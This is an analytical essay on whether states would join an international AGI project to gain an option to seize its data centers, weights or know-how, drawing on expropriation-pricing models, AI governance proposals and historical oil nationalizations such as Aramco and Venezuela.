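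### A small share of an uncertain prize

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organization Forethought, describes a project in which a group of democracies would jointly build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The United States would own 52% of the project. The other eight founders, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, would together own 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agree to stop training frontier models themselves, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. Half of the data centers would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries.

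Forethought expects the largest training run, the computation that produces a new model, to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the eight smaller founders split their 15% equally, each would pay roughly $20 billion towards it. That is a lot of money for New Zealand, but it is about a fiftieth of what a country would pay to fund the run alone.

Nobody knows what the result would be worth. Forethought suggests that American leaders might come to see AI as about as important as electricity, flight or the internet. Or they might expect a runaway acceleration, in which AI software could become 100,000 times more efficient within a year and the economy could begin to double annually. Forethought thinks leaders are more likely to hold the first belief, but that an international project is more likely if they hold the second. Today's AI companies are hard to value too. Lichtenberg (2026),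 in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May 2026, after growing 47-fold since early 2025.

As in Kogut's account, a small stake limits what the state can lose, but it must also give the state something that outsiders don't get. In Forethought's plan, a smaller founder would host some of the data centers. Forethought wants to spread them out to protect against a takeover by the United States, but this would also give each of the other founders something to seize.

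This reasoning applies least to the United States. The leading American AI companies are on its territory, so it can nationalize them without joining the project. The plan would also put half of the project's data centers where it could not seize them. Joining would add only what the partners bring, such as money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. A country with no leading AI company has more to gain, because it may have little worth seizing until a project builds there.

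Even such a country doesn't have to join a project to attract data centers. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes an agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates that includes plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced chips a year. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* suggests that Gulf governments might "even try to seize control of the chips". A host has this power whether or not it owns a share. The takeover motive can therefore explain why a state joins only if membership brings it assets that it could not attract just by hosting data centers, or the staff and knowledge to use them.

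### Seizing, buying and leaving

A state that joins an AI project may get three options, only one of which is to nationalize. A state must host some of the project's facilities to have that option, since it can seize only what lies within its jurisdiction. Bostrom mentions it as a last-resort defense for other governments, which might seize an American AGI company's data centers on their territory if the United States broke its promises to the company's foreign shareholders.

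A host may benefit from this power without using it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, the host states could gain leverage in diplomatic disputes because moving would be expensive. The other members of an AI project might make concessions to a host that never seized anything, just as General Motors paid Fiat to give up its put.

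A member can also raise its share without seizing anything, by buying more. This is the closest match to Kogut's call option. Under Forethought's plan, a country could buy a small stake early and add to it in a later stage. But the country would gain little from this unless the project fixed the later price in advance. It also couldn't buy control, because the United States would keep 52% of the votes and most decisions would need only a simple majority.

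The remaining option is to leave with the know-how, by bringing engineers home and starting a national program. A member could do this even if it hosted no data centers. Forethought's plan would forbid members to train frontier models outside the project, so the state would have to break the treaty or withdraw from it, but the knowledge might be worth that. Egan recounts that the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed roughly as well as OpenAI's o1, a little more than four months after o1 came out. Many people believe that DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, either by training R1 on o1's outputs or through informal conversations. But DeepSeek was an outsider, which weakens the argument that a state has to join a project to learn from it.

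### What a host could take

Buildings and chips are the easiest parts of the project to seize. A chip can work for only one owner at a time, so when the host takes it, the other members lose it. Egan says computing hardware is much easier for governments to control than algorithms and know-how, because it is physical and comes from a narrow supply chain.

A host state that seizes a data center may be unable to run it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025), a review of 775 data center projects outside the United States, concludes that building locally does not guarantee a country control over its computing if foreign companies operate the sites. Those companies may also have to obey their home governments. The operator might therefore respond to a seizure by withdrawing its staff and software support.

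Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are different because a state can copy them without depriving anyone of them. A host that copied the weights would still need enough computers to run the model, so a data center that contained both would be the most tempting target. But if the other members kept their own copies, they and the host would all have the model, and no one would have it exclusively. The host might not even need to nationalize anything, since it could get the same model by copying the weights secretly.

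A copied model also loses value quickly. Egan reports that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, so after two years a competitor could match the copied model with about an eighth of the computing. The blogger jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, expects an even faster decline. In a thought experiment about an American takeover of Anthropic, a model the government obtains under pressure falls behind the frontier within three months.

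To keep up, the host would need the researchers to make new models. jhallard, who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues that much of the most valuable knowledge is tacit judgment about which experiments to try and how to interpret odd results, which a government can't seize and hand to someone else. The most important researchers are often rich enough to leave, and many care about how others use their work. Even willing researchers may not make a good team. Meta hired leading researchers from rival labs on enormous pay packages, but according to jhallard it had not regained a place among the top American labs by early 2026.

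This is one former insider's judgment, and the takeover of Anthropic is hypothetical. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* supports the same point for China, where the government has far more power over companies. A nationalized lab that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers.

### Why an AI project may be unusually exposed

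Despite these losses, Bostrom thinks AGI companies may be at greater risk of nationalization than defense contractors. The American government depends on companies such as Lockheed Martin for its weapons and regulates them closely, but it doesn't usually own them. Bostrom says these contractors have protected themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts.

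AGI companies could copy these tactics, but he gives reasons why they might not work as well. If AI improved very rapidly, the companies could make enormous windfall profits or become extremely important to national security. Either would make them a tempting political target. They would also employ few people for their size, so a politician who took one over would face fewer angry workers than one who closed a weapons factory. The public might also blame the companies for destroying jobs elsewhere.

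Bostrom is writing about private companies here, but he sees a similar danger in a project owned only by governments. His example is Intelsat, the organization through which many countries jointly built a satellite communications network, and the model for Forethought's plan. He argues that member states could be more confident that the host would not seize an AI project "when the stakes become high" if private investors owned part of it. Rich and powerful people in the host country would then lose money from a seizure and try to prevent it.

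The Cairo Review's analysis lists events that could push the United States to take over its own labs. For instance, a model might cross a widely recognized threshold in hacking or biology, or the armed forces might come to depend on a private model. The government might learn of a major advance too late to assess it, or China might make a breakthrough. If these events would lead a government to take over a company, they might also lead a host to take over a joint project. They would play the same role as the unexpected market growth in Kogut's study.

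The same analysis treats outright seizure as a last resort. A government can first require companies to report what they are doing, restrict who may use a model, or reserve computing power for its own work. If a host government could get most of what it wanted from a joint project in these ways, it would have less reason to take ownership, so the option to do so would be worth less.

### Expropriation as an option in finance

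*Pricing expropriation risk in natural resource contracts* (Schwartz and Trolle, 2008) calculates what a government's power to seize an oil field is worth. In its main example, a private company produces 10 million barrels a year for ten years and pays 60% of its profit in tax. If the government seized the field, it would get all of the profit. But it would have to compensate the company, and its own oil company would spend $15 on each barrel, compared with the private company's $10. Investors would also trust the government less, which Schwartz and Trolle assume would cost it $1 billion.

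The government can seize the field in any month. It does so only if the gain exceeds all of these costs and also the value of keeping the option for later. Schwartz and Trolle simulated thousands of possible oil price paths to work out what the option was worth.

In October 1990, during the Gulf crisis, oil cost about $41 a barrel, but the option was worth only about half a million dollars because the high price seemed unlikely to last. Contracts for later delivery were much cheaper. In April 2006, when oil cost $78 and the discount for later delivery was much smaller, the option was worth $159 million. By analogy, a state would gain little from seizing an AI project whose lead was about to disappear, and much more if the lead looked likely to last.

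The option cost the company far more than it was worth to the government. In the 2006 case, the threat of seizure cut the field's value to the company from $1,978 million to $993 million, a loss of $985 million, while the government gained $159 million. The difference was waste, caused by costlier production and lost trust. Schwartz and Trolle point out that a company that expects this will bid less for the right to drill, so the government ends up bearing the waste. The government would do better to promise never to seize the field, but in a country with weak courts nobody would believe the promise.

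Di Corato (2010), in *Profit Sharing under the Threat of Nationalization*, comes closer to a joint AI project, because the host owns part of the venture. A foreign company pays for a mine or an oil field and shares the profits with the government, which holds a call option to nationalize the whole venture. If it does, it gains the company's share of the profits but pays a fixed cost that covers sanctions, lost reputation and the lack of skilled managers. Let θ be the company's share, V the value of all future profits and N the fixed cost. The government should nationalize once

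θV = N × β / (β − 1)

where β is a number greater than 1 that depends on the interest rate and on how fast and how unpredictably profits grow. With the values in Di Corato's numerical example, β / (β − 1) is about 1.9. The government therefore waits until the company's share is worth almost twice the cost of taking it. If profits were twice as volatile, it would wait until the share was worth 2.9 times the cost.

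A host with a larger share of the profits gains less from nationalizing, so it waits longer. But the company knows about the threat when it negotiates the split. In the numerical example, the company gets about 89% of the profits, compared with 76% under Di Corato's formula if the host can't nationalize. In effect, the host pays for its option by accepting about 11% of the profits instead of 24%.

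### The payoff from seizing an AI project

These models can be adapted to a joint AI project. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. By seizing the project, a host gains

(1 − d)V − C − R − aV

Here V is the value of the project if it continues undisturbed, *a* is the host's share, and *d* is the fraction of the value that the seizure destroys. C is the compensation the host pays the other members, and R is the host's loss from their retaliation. The last term accounts for the share the host already had and gives up, just as the government in Schwartz and Trolle's model gives up its tax on the oil company.

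Suppose the project is equally likely to be worth $160 billion or $40 billion, and the host owns 40% of it. If the host seized the project, it would pay no compensation, but the seizure would destroy 30% of the project's value and retaliation would cost the host $30 billion. In the good case, the host would seize assets worth $112 billion, give up its $64 billion share and lose $30 billion to retaliation, for a gain of $18 billion. In the bad case, it would seize $28 billion, give up $16 billion and lose $30 billion, leaving it $18 billion worse off, so it wouldn't seize the project. Ignoring interest, the option to seize is worth $9 billion, the average of $18 billion and nothing.

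The table changes one assumption at a time. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Assumption | Gain from seizing in the good case | Gain from seizing in the bad case | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 18 | −18 | 9 |
| Project worth 190 or 10 | 27 | −27 | 13.5 |
| Seizure destroys 10% | 50 | −10 | 25 |
| Seizure destroys 50% | −14 | −26 | 0 |
| Host owns 20% | 50 | −10 | 25 |
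| Host owns 52% | −1.2 | −22.8 | 0 |
| Host pays half the market value of the other shares | −30 | −30 | 0 |

The fraction destroyed may shrink over time, because AI companies are trying to automate their own research. jhallard suggests that a government could control a lab run by 15 executives and many AI systems much more easily than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. If so, a host would have a reason to join early and wait.

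The formula shows small owners gaining the most from a takeover only because it assumes that the host can seize the entire project. In Forethought's plan, a founder with a 2% share would host only a small part of the project's data centers. If it seized them, it would probably lose its share in everything elsewhere.

Retaliation could also cost more than $30 billion. The Netherlands and Japan, for instance, could stop supplying equipment that chipmakers need. A host cut off from new chips would soon have outdated machines. Retaliation could include force as well. Brookings describes Iranian drone attacks that damaged three of Amazon's data centers in the Middle East in March 2026.

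Compensation can remove the incentive to seize the project. Suppose the host must pay half the market value of the other members' 60% stake. In the good case, that stake is worth $96 billion, so the host pays $48 billion and its $18 billion gain becomes a $30 billion loss. In the bad case, it pays $12 billion and also ends up $30 billion worse off. The loss is the same because the host takes 60% of the project's value, pays 30% in compensation and loses the other 30% to the damage the seizure causes, which leaves only the cost of retaliation. With these numbers, no rise in the project's value would make a seizure profitable, and even without retaliation the host would only break even. In the good case, the host gains only if it pays less than about 19% of the stake's market value.

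The other members seem to have little reason to give a host this option. They would lose $96 billion in the good case, or $48 billion on average, while the host would gain only $9 billion from the option, even if it paid no compensation. If the members saw the danger, they would demand far more for accepting it than the host would be willing to pay. The carmaker's right to buy out the chemicals firm was different mainly because it cost one partner exactly what it gave the other. Here, both sides would be better off if the host could give up its power to seize the project.

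A host might still get the option if the other members misjudged the host. They can't observe how much it fears retaliation, so a government that would seize the project may look like one that never would. *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, which uses data on 2,468 oil agreements in 38 countries, finds that when only the host knows how much a seizure would hurt it, even the best possible contracts lead to some seizures. The founders of an AI project might also accept some risk of a takeover to get cheap electricity or a good site.

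The argument is stronger if the host wants control as well as money. Suppose that, in the good case, it would pay an extra $50 billion to be the only country with the most advanced AI, perhaps for military reasons. Then it would gain $20 billion from a seizure even after paying half the market value of the other shares. But that extra value depends on keeping the AI from everyone else. If the other members had copies of the model weights and enough computers of their own to run them, the host would not get the monopoly it had paid for.

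## The case that states would join for other reasons

A government might want a share in an international AI project without intending to take it over. The people who have designed such projects expect states to join to share the cost, secure supplies, and keep some control over AI that another country would otherwise build alone. A state that hoped to seize the project might also do better by hosting the project's data centers without joining.

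### What proposals offer the members

The United States could build advanced AI by itself, so any proposal needs a reason for it to accept partners. Besides shared costs, Forethought cites access to talent and chips. Foreign researchers might not want to help build AGI that the United States alone would control, and some of the best American researchers might be reluctant to work on a purely national project. Partners could also give the project priority for advanced chips, or even agree to sell the best ones to nobody else.

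*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) makes a similar case for a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies. The partnership could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which governments would probably borrow. If several governments shared the borrowing, each would take on less debt, and lenders might charge less interest because they would be spreading their risk. The allies also have things the United States needs. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan makes most of the chips, Britain and Canada have skilled researchers, and France and Scandinavia have plenty of cheap electricity.

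These contributions give the allies leverage. According to Forethought, they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China, or forbid their citizens to work on American AI projects. They could also threaten to build advanced AI without the United States. Belfield thinks this last threat might have some effect, although the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China.

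The other states' main motive is to avoid exclusion. If the United States built AGI alone, they would have little control over it and no guaranteed share of its benefits, and Forethought warns that at worst they could lose all their power. Suppose that losing access to advanced AI would cost a country $100 billion, and that joining a project reduces the chance of this from 40% to 10%. Membership is then worth $30 billion, more than the roughly $20 billion that a smaller founder would pay towards the largest training run in Forethought's plan. This calculation involves no takeover, and it would be the same if everyone knew exactly how valuable AI would be.

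Belfield's closest comparison is the program that developed the F-35 fighter, which the United States led and several allies helped pay for. It had three tiers of partner. A country's tier reflected how much it paid, and affected how much technology it received, which contracts its companies could bid for and how soon it got access. A country can want these benefits without wanting to own the program.

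But these are researchers' arguments for why states should join, and no government has endorsed them as its own reasons. A government that hoped to seize a project's assets would be unlikely to say so, and someone trying to persuade other states to join would have no reason to mention it. The absence of this motive from the proposals is therefore only weak evidence that states don't have it.

A state's requests in negotiations would be better evidence of its motives. A state that fears exclusion should ask for votes and guaranteed access, wherever the computers are. One that is planning a takeover should insist on data centers on its own territory, a complete copy of the model weights, and technical jobs for its citizens. Some requests fit both motives. A local data center, for example, also protects a country whose partners might cut off its access.

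A state can also have several reasons to join. Suppose membership costs $50 billion and a state values its share of the profits and its secure access at $45 billion together. It wouldn't join for these alone. If it also values the option to seize the project at $9 billion, it would join, although the option accounts for only a sixth of the total value. If the profits and access were worth $60 billion, it would join even without the option.

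### Hosts that own no share

A host's power over the assets on its territory doesn't depend on owning a share. The United States used this power in June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's two most capable models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

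The government has not published the order's legal basis, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it was probably export law. American export rules cover technical information as well as goods, and treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing for the website Lawfare, note that the department had never before applied export controls to an AI model.

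The two sides disagreed about whether the order was necessary. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department said it could reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

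OpenAI had meanwhile agreed at the government's request to release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government had in effect begun licensing advanced models without explicit authority from Congress.

None of this depended on owning a share in either company. It was also cheap for the government, which would normally have owed compensation for nationalizing the companies.

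The episode showed other countries that they could be excluded. Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and said the European Union needed its own AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense institute RUSI, describes decisions about who may use advanced models as moving out of open politics and into national security. As of October, the US government had still not published its rules for new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, lists as one unknown whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

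The case shows that a host can stop people from using a model, which is a lesser power than taking it over. The order did not give the government the model weights or the team that made them. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that even the ban was hard to maintain because comparable models remained available elsewhere. War on the Rocks, a website on defense policy, warned that unpredictable pauses in American access could push companies and governments towards Chinese models.

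Owning a share in a project reduces what a host gains by seizing its assets. In the earlier example, the host with a 40% share gained only $18 billion in the good case because it gave up a share worth $64 billion, while a host without a share would gain the full $82 billion.

The member collects its share of the profits until then, but it has to pay for that share. At a fair price, 40% of a project worth $100 billion on average costs $40 billion. A state that plans to seize the project if it goes well would be paying in advance for something it intends to take anyway.

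For a state planning a takeover, membership must therefore bring enough extra assets or skills to make up for the smaller gain. The table compares, in billions of dollars, a member with outsiders that attract different fractions of the project. It assumes that retaliation costs $30 billion however much the host seizes, and that seizing destroys 30% of the value.

| Host | Gain from seizing in the good case | Gain from seizing in the bad case | Value of the option |
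|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider hosting the whole project | 82 | −2 | 41 |
| Outsider hosting 43% of it | 18 | −18 | 9 |
| Outsider hosting 30% of it | 3.6 | −21.6 | 1.8 |
| Member with a 40% share, hosting the whole project | 18 | −18 | 9 |

If a country could attract more than about 43% of the project without joining, its option would be worth more if it stayed out. If it could attract only 30%, and joining would bring it the other 70%, membership would raise the value of its option from $1.8 billion to $9 billion. In practice, the other members would be unlikely to put the whole project in one country.

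Skills could matter more than buildings. An outsider that relies on foreign operators to run its data centers might destroy most of the value by seizing the sites, while a member might have engineers who had worked on the project for years. With the numbers above, an outsider that hosted everything but destroyed 70% of the value would gain $18 billion in the good case, the same as a member that destroyed 30%. A state that expected to destroy more than 70% as an outsider would have a reason to join and train its people before seizing anything.

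The partners might also offer a host government a share so that it has less to gain from seizing the project. *Mode of International Investment and Endogenous Risk of Expropriation* (2011) models foreign investment in a country whose rulers may seize assets. A foreign company bears that risk if it owns its assets outright, but in a joint venture the local owner bears it. In an AI project, the local owner would be the host government, so it would be seizing part of its own investment. A host may therefore be a member because its partners wanted protection from it.

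### Members that host nothing

Many members would have no data center to seize. In Belfield's partnership, all the computing clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. He expects the United States to consult its allies but make the decisions itself, though an unhappy ally could always withdraw. He still thinks the allies would strongly prefer this to a project of their own. If he is right, access and some influence would be enough to persuade them to join.

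Forethought's plan puts half of the computing outside the United States, but its draft treaty reserves this half for "a Founding Member country or countries". One founder could host all of it, and countries that bought shares later would host none.

Such a member could still nationalize companies on its own territory. The Netherlands, for example, could take over ASML, which makes machines for printing chips. But it could do that without joining, so this power isn't a reason to join.

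A member could also leave with what its engineers had learned, but the host country has some control over how much they learn. The June 2026 order applied to Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers, and a similar order could suddenly shut a member's engineers out of a joint project. Belfield expects strict security even in normal times, with intrusive vetting and work in windowless secure rooms. Engineers who see only part of the work will learn less, but they will keep what they have learned even if an order shuts them out.

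The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows the risk of joining on weak terms. Belfield recounts that Britain and Canada handed over research and some of their scientists, but the United States kept them out of decisions and denied them access to the bomb after the war. Membership had not given them a facility they could seize or guaranteed them access to the bomb.

The option account can explain why some of these states would join. Under Forethought's plan, only founders could ask for a data center when the project expands, so a state that hosts nothing at the start might become a founder partly to keep open the chance of hosting. Its first payment would then buy a chance to obtain assets that it could later seize, which is a much weaker position than already having them.

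### What a state loses by seizing a project

Valuable assets on a host's territory may be worth much less without the people who ran them. *Expropriation risk and technology* (Opp, 2012) uses this to explain why companies invest in countries where no court would stop the government from seizing their property. The company's superior technology protects it, because the government would lose that technology by seizing the business.

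Opp's 2008 working paper, an earlier version with the same title, sets out the model in detail. Each year, the company spends I and produces output worth Y. The government can accept an agreed payment or seize the entire output. If it seizes the output, the company leaves for good, and the government runs the business alone, earning only a fraction ρ of the best profit the company could make. Call that profit π, and let δ be what a dollar next year is worth to the government today. Even if the company offered its entire profit every year, the government would keep the agreement only if

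(Y − I) / (1 − δ) ≥ Y + δρπ / (1 − δ)

The left side is the value of collecting the company's profit forever, and the right side is the value of taking this year's output and then running the business with less skill.

Suppose the company spends $60 million a year and produces $100 million, and the government values a dollar next year at 70 cents today. Collecting the $40 million profit every year forever is worth about $133 million to the government. Seizing the company's output would bring it $100 million at once, because the company has already paid this year's costs. The government would therefore do better to seize if it could then earn more than $14.3 million a year alone, which is about 36% of the company's profit, and a company that foresaw this would not invest.

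In Opp's model, the company can also invest less, which leaves less to seize. The table applies his formulas to one of his numerical examples. All figures are percentages of the profit the company could make if there were no risk of seizure.

| What the state could earn alone | What the state collects each year | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 36 |
| 25 | 79 | 18 |
| 51 | 97 | 0 |
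| 58 | 89 | 0 |
| 60 | 60 | No investment |

A more capable state can demand more from the company, but only up to a point. Above 51%, the company has to cut its investment to make a seizure less tempting, which leaves less profit for the state to collect. Above about 59%, the company stays away, and the state gets only what it can earn alone.

Opp predicts that governments will seize businesses with simple technology first. As suggestive evidence, he cites Stephen Kobrin's records of 563 expropriations between 1960 and 1979, which show that mining, oil and utility companies faced a higher risk than manufacturers. American manufacturers spend 3.3% of their revenue on research, compared with 1.1% for extraction companies and 0.1% for utilities. But mines and power grids are also harder to move than a factory's machines, which could explain the pattern. If Opp is right, a state would be more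 likely to seize an AI project's power station than its research laboratory.

For AI, the loss could be worse than in the model, which assumes the state's ability stays a fixed fraction of the company's. After seizing an AI project, a state could lose researchers and chip supplies while rival AI models kept improving. If what the state could earn alone halved every year, a seizure would pay off for the government in the example only if it could initially earn at least 77% of the company's profit, rather than 36%. Opp notes that carmakers produce outdated models in countries where they fear losing their technology, and that the prospect of newer technology discourages a seizure. Partners in an AI project could similarly withhold their newest models from a host they didn't trust.

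The damage might spread to other research in the country. *How Does Expropriation Risk Affect Innovation?* (Benavente, Bravo-Ortega and colleagues) finds that a higher risk of expropriation reduces research spending, research staff and patents. However, the paper counts corruption as a form of this risk, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of a single seizure.

Future losses deter only a government that cares about the future. In the example, a government that valued a dollar next year at less than 60 cents would seize the output even if it could earn nothing afterwards. Opp attributes such sudden impatience to changes of government. A government that expected advanced AI to decide a war within months might be just as impatient. It might also value control for its own sake, which in Opp's model has the same effect as being better at running the business.

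Opp also compares the company to the seller of a call option that the government holds, because the company has to pay more to prevent a seizure when output is unexpectedly high. In the table, a state that could earn 25% of the profit without the company collects more than one that could earn nothing. A member of an AI project might likewise train its own engineers to get better terms from its partners. But if the partners came to believe that the member could manage without them, they might send their next chips and models to another country, and the member could end up with less than if it had learned less.

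## What governments have done with shares in joint projects

The main weakness of Kogut's evidence is that planned and improvised buyouts look the same in his data. Governments sometimes leave better evidence, because they sign public agreements and their diplomats write down what they think the other side wants. We can compare what a state asked for at the start with what it did after new information arrived.

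None of the episodes below shows a state joining a project mainly for the chance to take it over later. Saudi Arabia came closest, because it negotiated a timetable for majority ownership of its oil industry before oil prices jumped. Other governments, including some that had never owned a share, took control of what they could once they had a reason to.

| State and project | Share and rights beforehand | News | What the state did | What it ended up with |
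|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, Aramco | 25%, rising to 51% by about 1983 | Oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74 | Bought a majority in 1974 and then the rest | The whole company |
| Venezuela, heavy-oil ventures | Minority shares | Oil prices rose in the 2000s | Demanded control in 2007 | Control, and a large bill for compensation |
| Iran, Eurodif | 10%, with a right to 10% of the output | Revolution in 1979 | Canceled, then asked for its uranium | A refund, but no enriched uranium |
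| United States, Intelsat | 60.1% of the votes | The network succeeded | Accepted a cap of 40% | A smaller share of a working network |
| Netherlands, Nexperia | None | Fear of losing technology to China | Took power over company decisions | A European company without its Chinese plants |

### Saudi Arabia and Aramco

Aramco, the Arabian American Oil Company, belonged to four American oil companies until Saudi Arabia bought into it. Late in 1972, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Abu Dhabi and Qatar reached a "participation" agreement with the companies that held their oil concessions. According to Resources' *International Oil*, a survey written soon afterwards, each government would start with a 25% share, which would rise in steps to 51% by 1983. The governments would pay book value, roughly what the companies had spent on wells and equipment minus depreciation. The price included some allowance for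 inflation but nothing for profits on future production.

Until a government's share reached 51%, the companies would make the final decisions. But they had to buy back as much of the government's oil as it wished to sell them, at an average price within an agreed range. In effect, each government held a put option on its own oil, which was useful because it had neither the experience nor the facilities to market the oil itself.

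Saudi Arabia bought its 25% of Aramco at book value, which turned out to be a very low price. Time's *Shadow over Aramco* reports that it paid more than $500 million. After oil prices roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, Aramco was producing 7.3 million barrels a day and making more than 50 cents on each, or about $1.3 billion a year. At that rate, a quarter of the company would earn back $500 million in about 18 months.

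According to *Resources*, the agreements in force in 1972 would have brought the Gulf governments about $1.45 a barrel by 1975, but *Time* put Saudi royalties and taxes at $7. The difference was a far larger surprise than any in Kogut's data on American manufacturing, and the Saudi government responded as his theory predicts. It told the companies it wanted more, and according to the encyclopedia article *Saudi Aramco*, it raised its share to 60% in 1974. Under the original timetable, it would not have had a majority for most of another decade. Saudi Aramco's company timeline, *1980s*, records that the government completed its purchase in 1980, with financial effect back to 1976.

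Extra profit gave the government little reason to hurry, though. On Time's figures, it already collected $7 in royalties and taxes on each barrel, while Aramco's owners shared about 50 cents. Moving from 25% to full ownership would have raised the government's income from about $7.13 a barrel to $7.50, or by 5%. The government probably cared more about deciding how much oil to produce and who could buy it.

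Saudi Arabia also avoided most of the damage that a sudden seizure can do. Aramco kept running the fields for the government until 1988, when a royal decree gave the work to a new Saudi company. In 1980 Aramco started a development program for professional staff, which soon admitted only Saudis and peaked at 910 participants in 1987. Arab News contrasts the gradual Saudi purchase with the confrontations elsewhere in the region.

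The participation agreement is good evidence that the Saudi government wanted a majority before it knew what would happen to the price of oil. But the agreement's timetable for buying shares was not a real option, because the government expected to buy the next shares whether the oil price rose or fell. The rise in the price led it to buy faster, and to buy more than it had agreed.

Saudi Arabia may also have had doubts about owning more of Aramco. In the US State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State*, American diplomats suggested that the Saudis might be worried about losing American interest in the kingdom as their own share of the company grew. Saudi Arabia still felt vulnerable to foreign attack, which gave it a reason to want American companies to keep some money invested there.

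A government could also take over a project without first buying a share in it, as Iraq did earlier in 1972 when it nationalized the main concessions of the Iraq Petroleum Company.

### Oil prices and nationalization

*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) looks for a pattern in nationalizations across the whole industry from 1960 to 2006. Its test is the closest parallel to Kogut's finding on unexpected market growth, because it also allows for a long-run trend, here in the price of oil.

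*High oil prices and return resource nationalism*, a VoxEU summary by Guriev and colleagues of an earlier version of their paper, counts 73 nationalizations of foreign-owned oil producers between 1960 and 2002. Most came in the 1970s, when oil was very expensive. Nationalizations almost stopped when prices fell in the 1980s and 1990s, and resumed when prices rose again. Governments also nationalized more often where political institutions put few limits on them. Both results held when Guriev and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between countries, so they don't merely reflect a few governments that are always hostile to foreign companies.

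A high oil price makes a field more tempting to seize, but a government should do better by keeping the foreign company and taxing it heavily, because foreign companies usually produce oil more efficiently. Guriev and colleagues argue that seizures still happen because the government is both a party to the bargain and the authority that enforces it, so the company has to rely, as in Opp's model, on the value of its future work to the government.

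Suppose keeping the foreign company is worth an extra $1 billion a year to the government, or $10 billion today at an interest rate of 10%. If the company's profit in a normal year is $4 billion, the government would lose by seizing that profit and driving the company away. But if a jump in the price lifts this year's profit to $12 billion, the government would gain $2 billion by seizing it. A tax that rose with the price could remove the temptation, but the company would have to trust the government to lower the tax when the price fell.

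In this account, a brief jump in the price is especially dangerous, because the government gets the windfall at once while future cooperation is worth no more than before. Schwartz and Trolle's model implies the opposite, because a government recovers the cost of a seizure only over several years. For an AI project, the danger from a brief jump in value depends on how soon a government would gain from a seizure.

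The 73 nationalizations are weaker evidence for the price result than they appear. All countries face much the same world price in a given year, so the test largely compares the 1970s with the decades that followed, when oil was cheaper. The 1970s differed in other ways too, since many former colonies were asserting control over foreign companies and governments were copying one another. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, studied 65 producing countries from 1945 to 2005 and found that nationalization did spread from country to country, but that oil prices and political institutions also predicted it. Governments were more likely to nationalize when they thought the companies' share of the revenue was unfair, and renegotiation led by the companies could make nationalization less likely.

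These studies record when governments took over, but not what they had intended when they let the companies in. In Venezuela, for example, ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips had to abandon projects worth billions of dollars in June 2007, and several other foreign companies gave up control of theirs to PDVSA, the national oil company. The projects in the Orinoco heavy-oil belt were joint ventures in which PDVSA already held minority shares. To a researcher who saw only the ownership records, it would look as if the state had taken a small share, waited for the price of oil to rise, and then taken control.

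But earlier governments had set up these ventures in the 1990s, when oil was cheap, because they wanted foreign money and technology. Their shares gave Venezuela something like an option, which Hugo Chávez used to take the ventures over after he became president in 1999. A state's partners in an AI project could likewise judge the present government's intentions correctly and still not know what its successors would do.

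Chávez's takeover also had a price, though nobody knew it in advance. In 2019, an arbitral tribunal ordered Venezuela to pay ConocoPhillips about $8.7 billion in compensation.

### Projects beyond a member's reach

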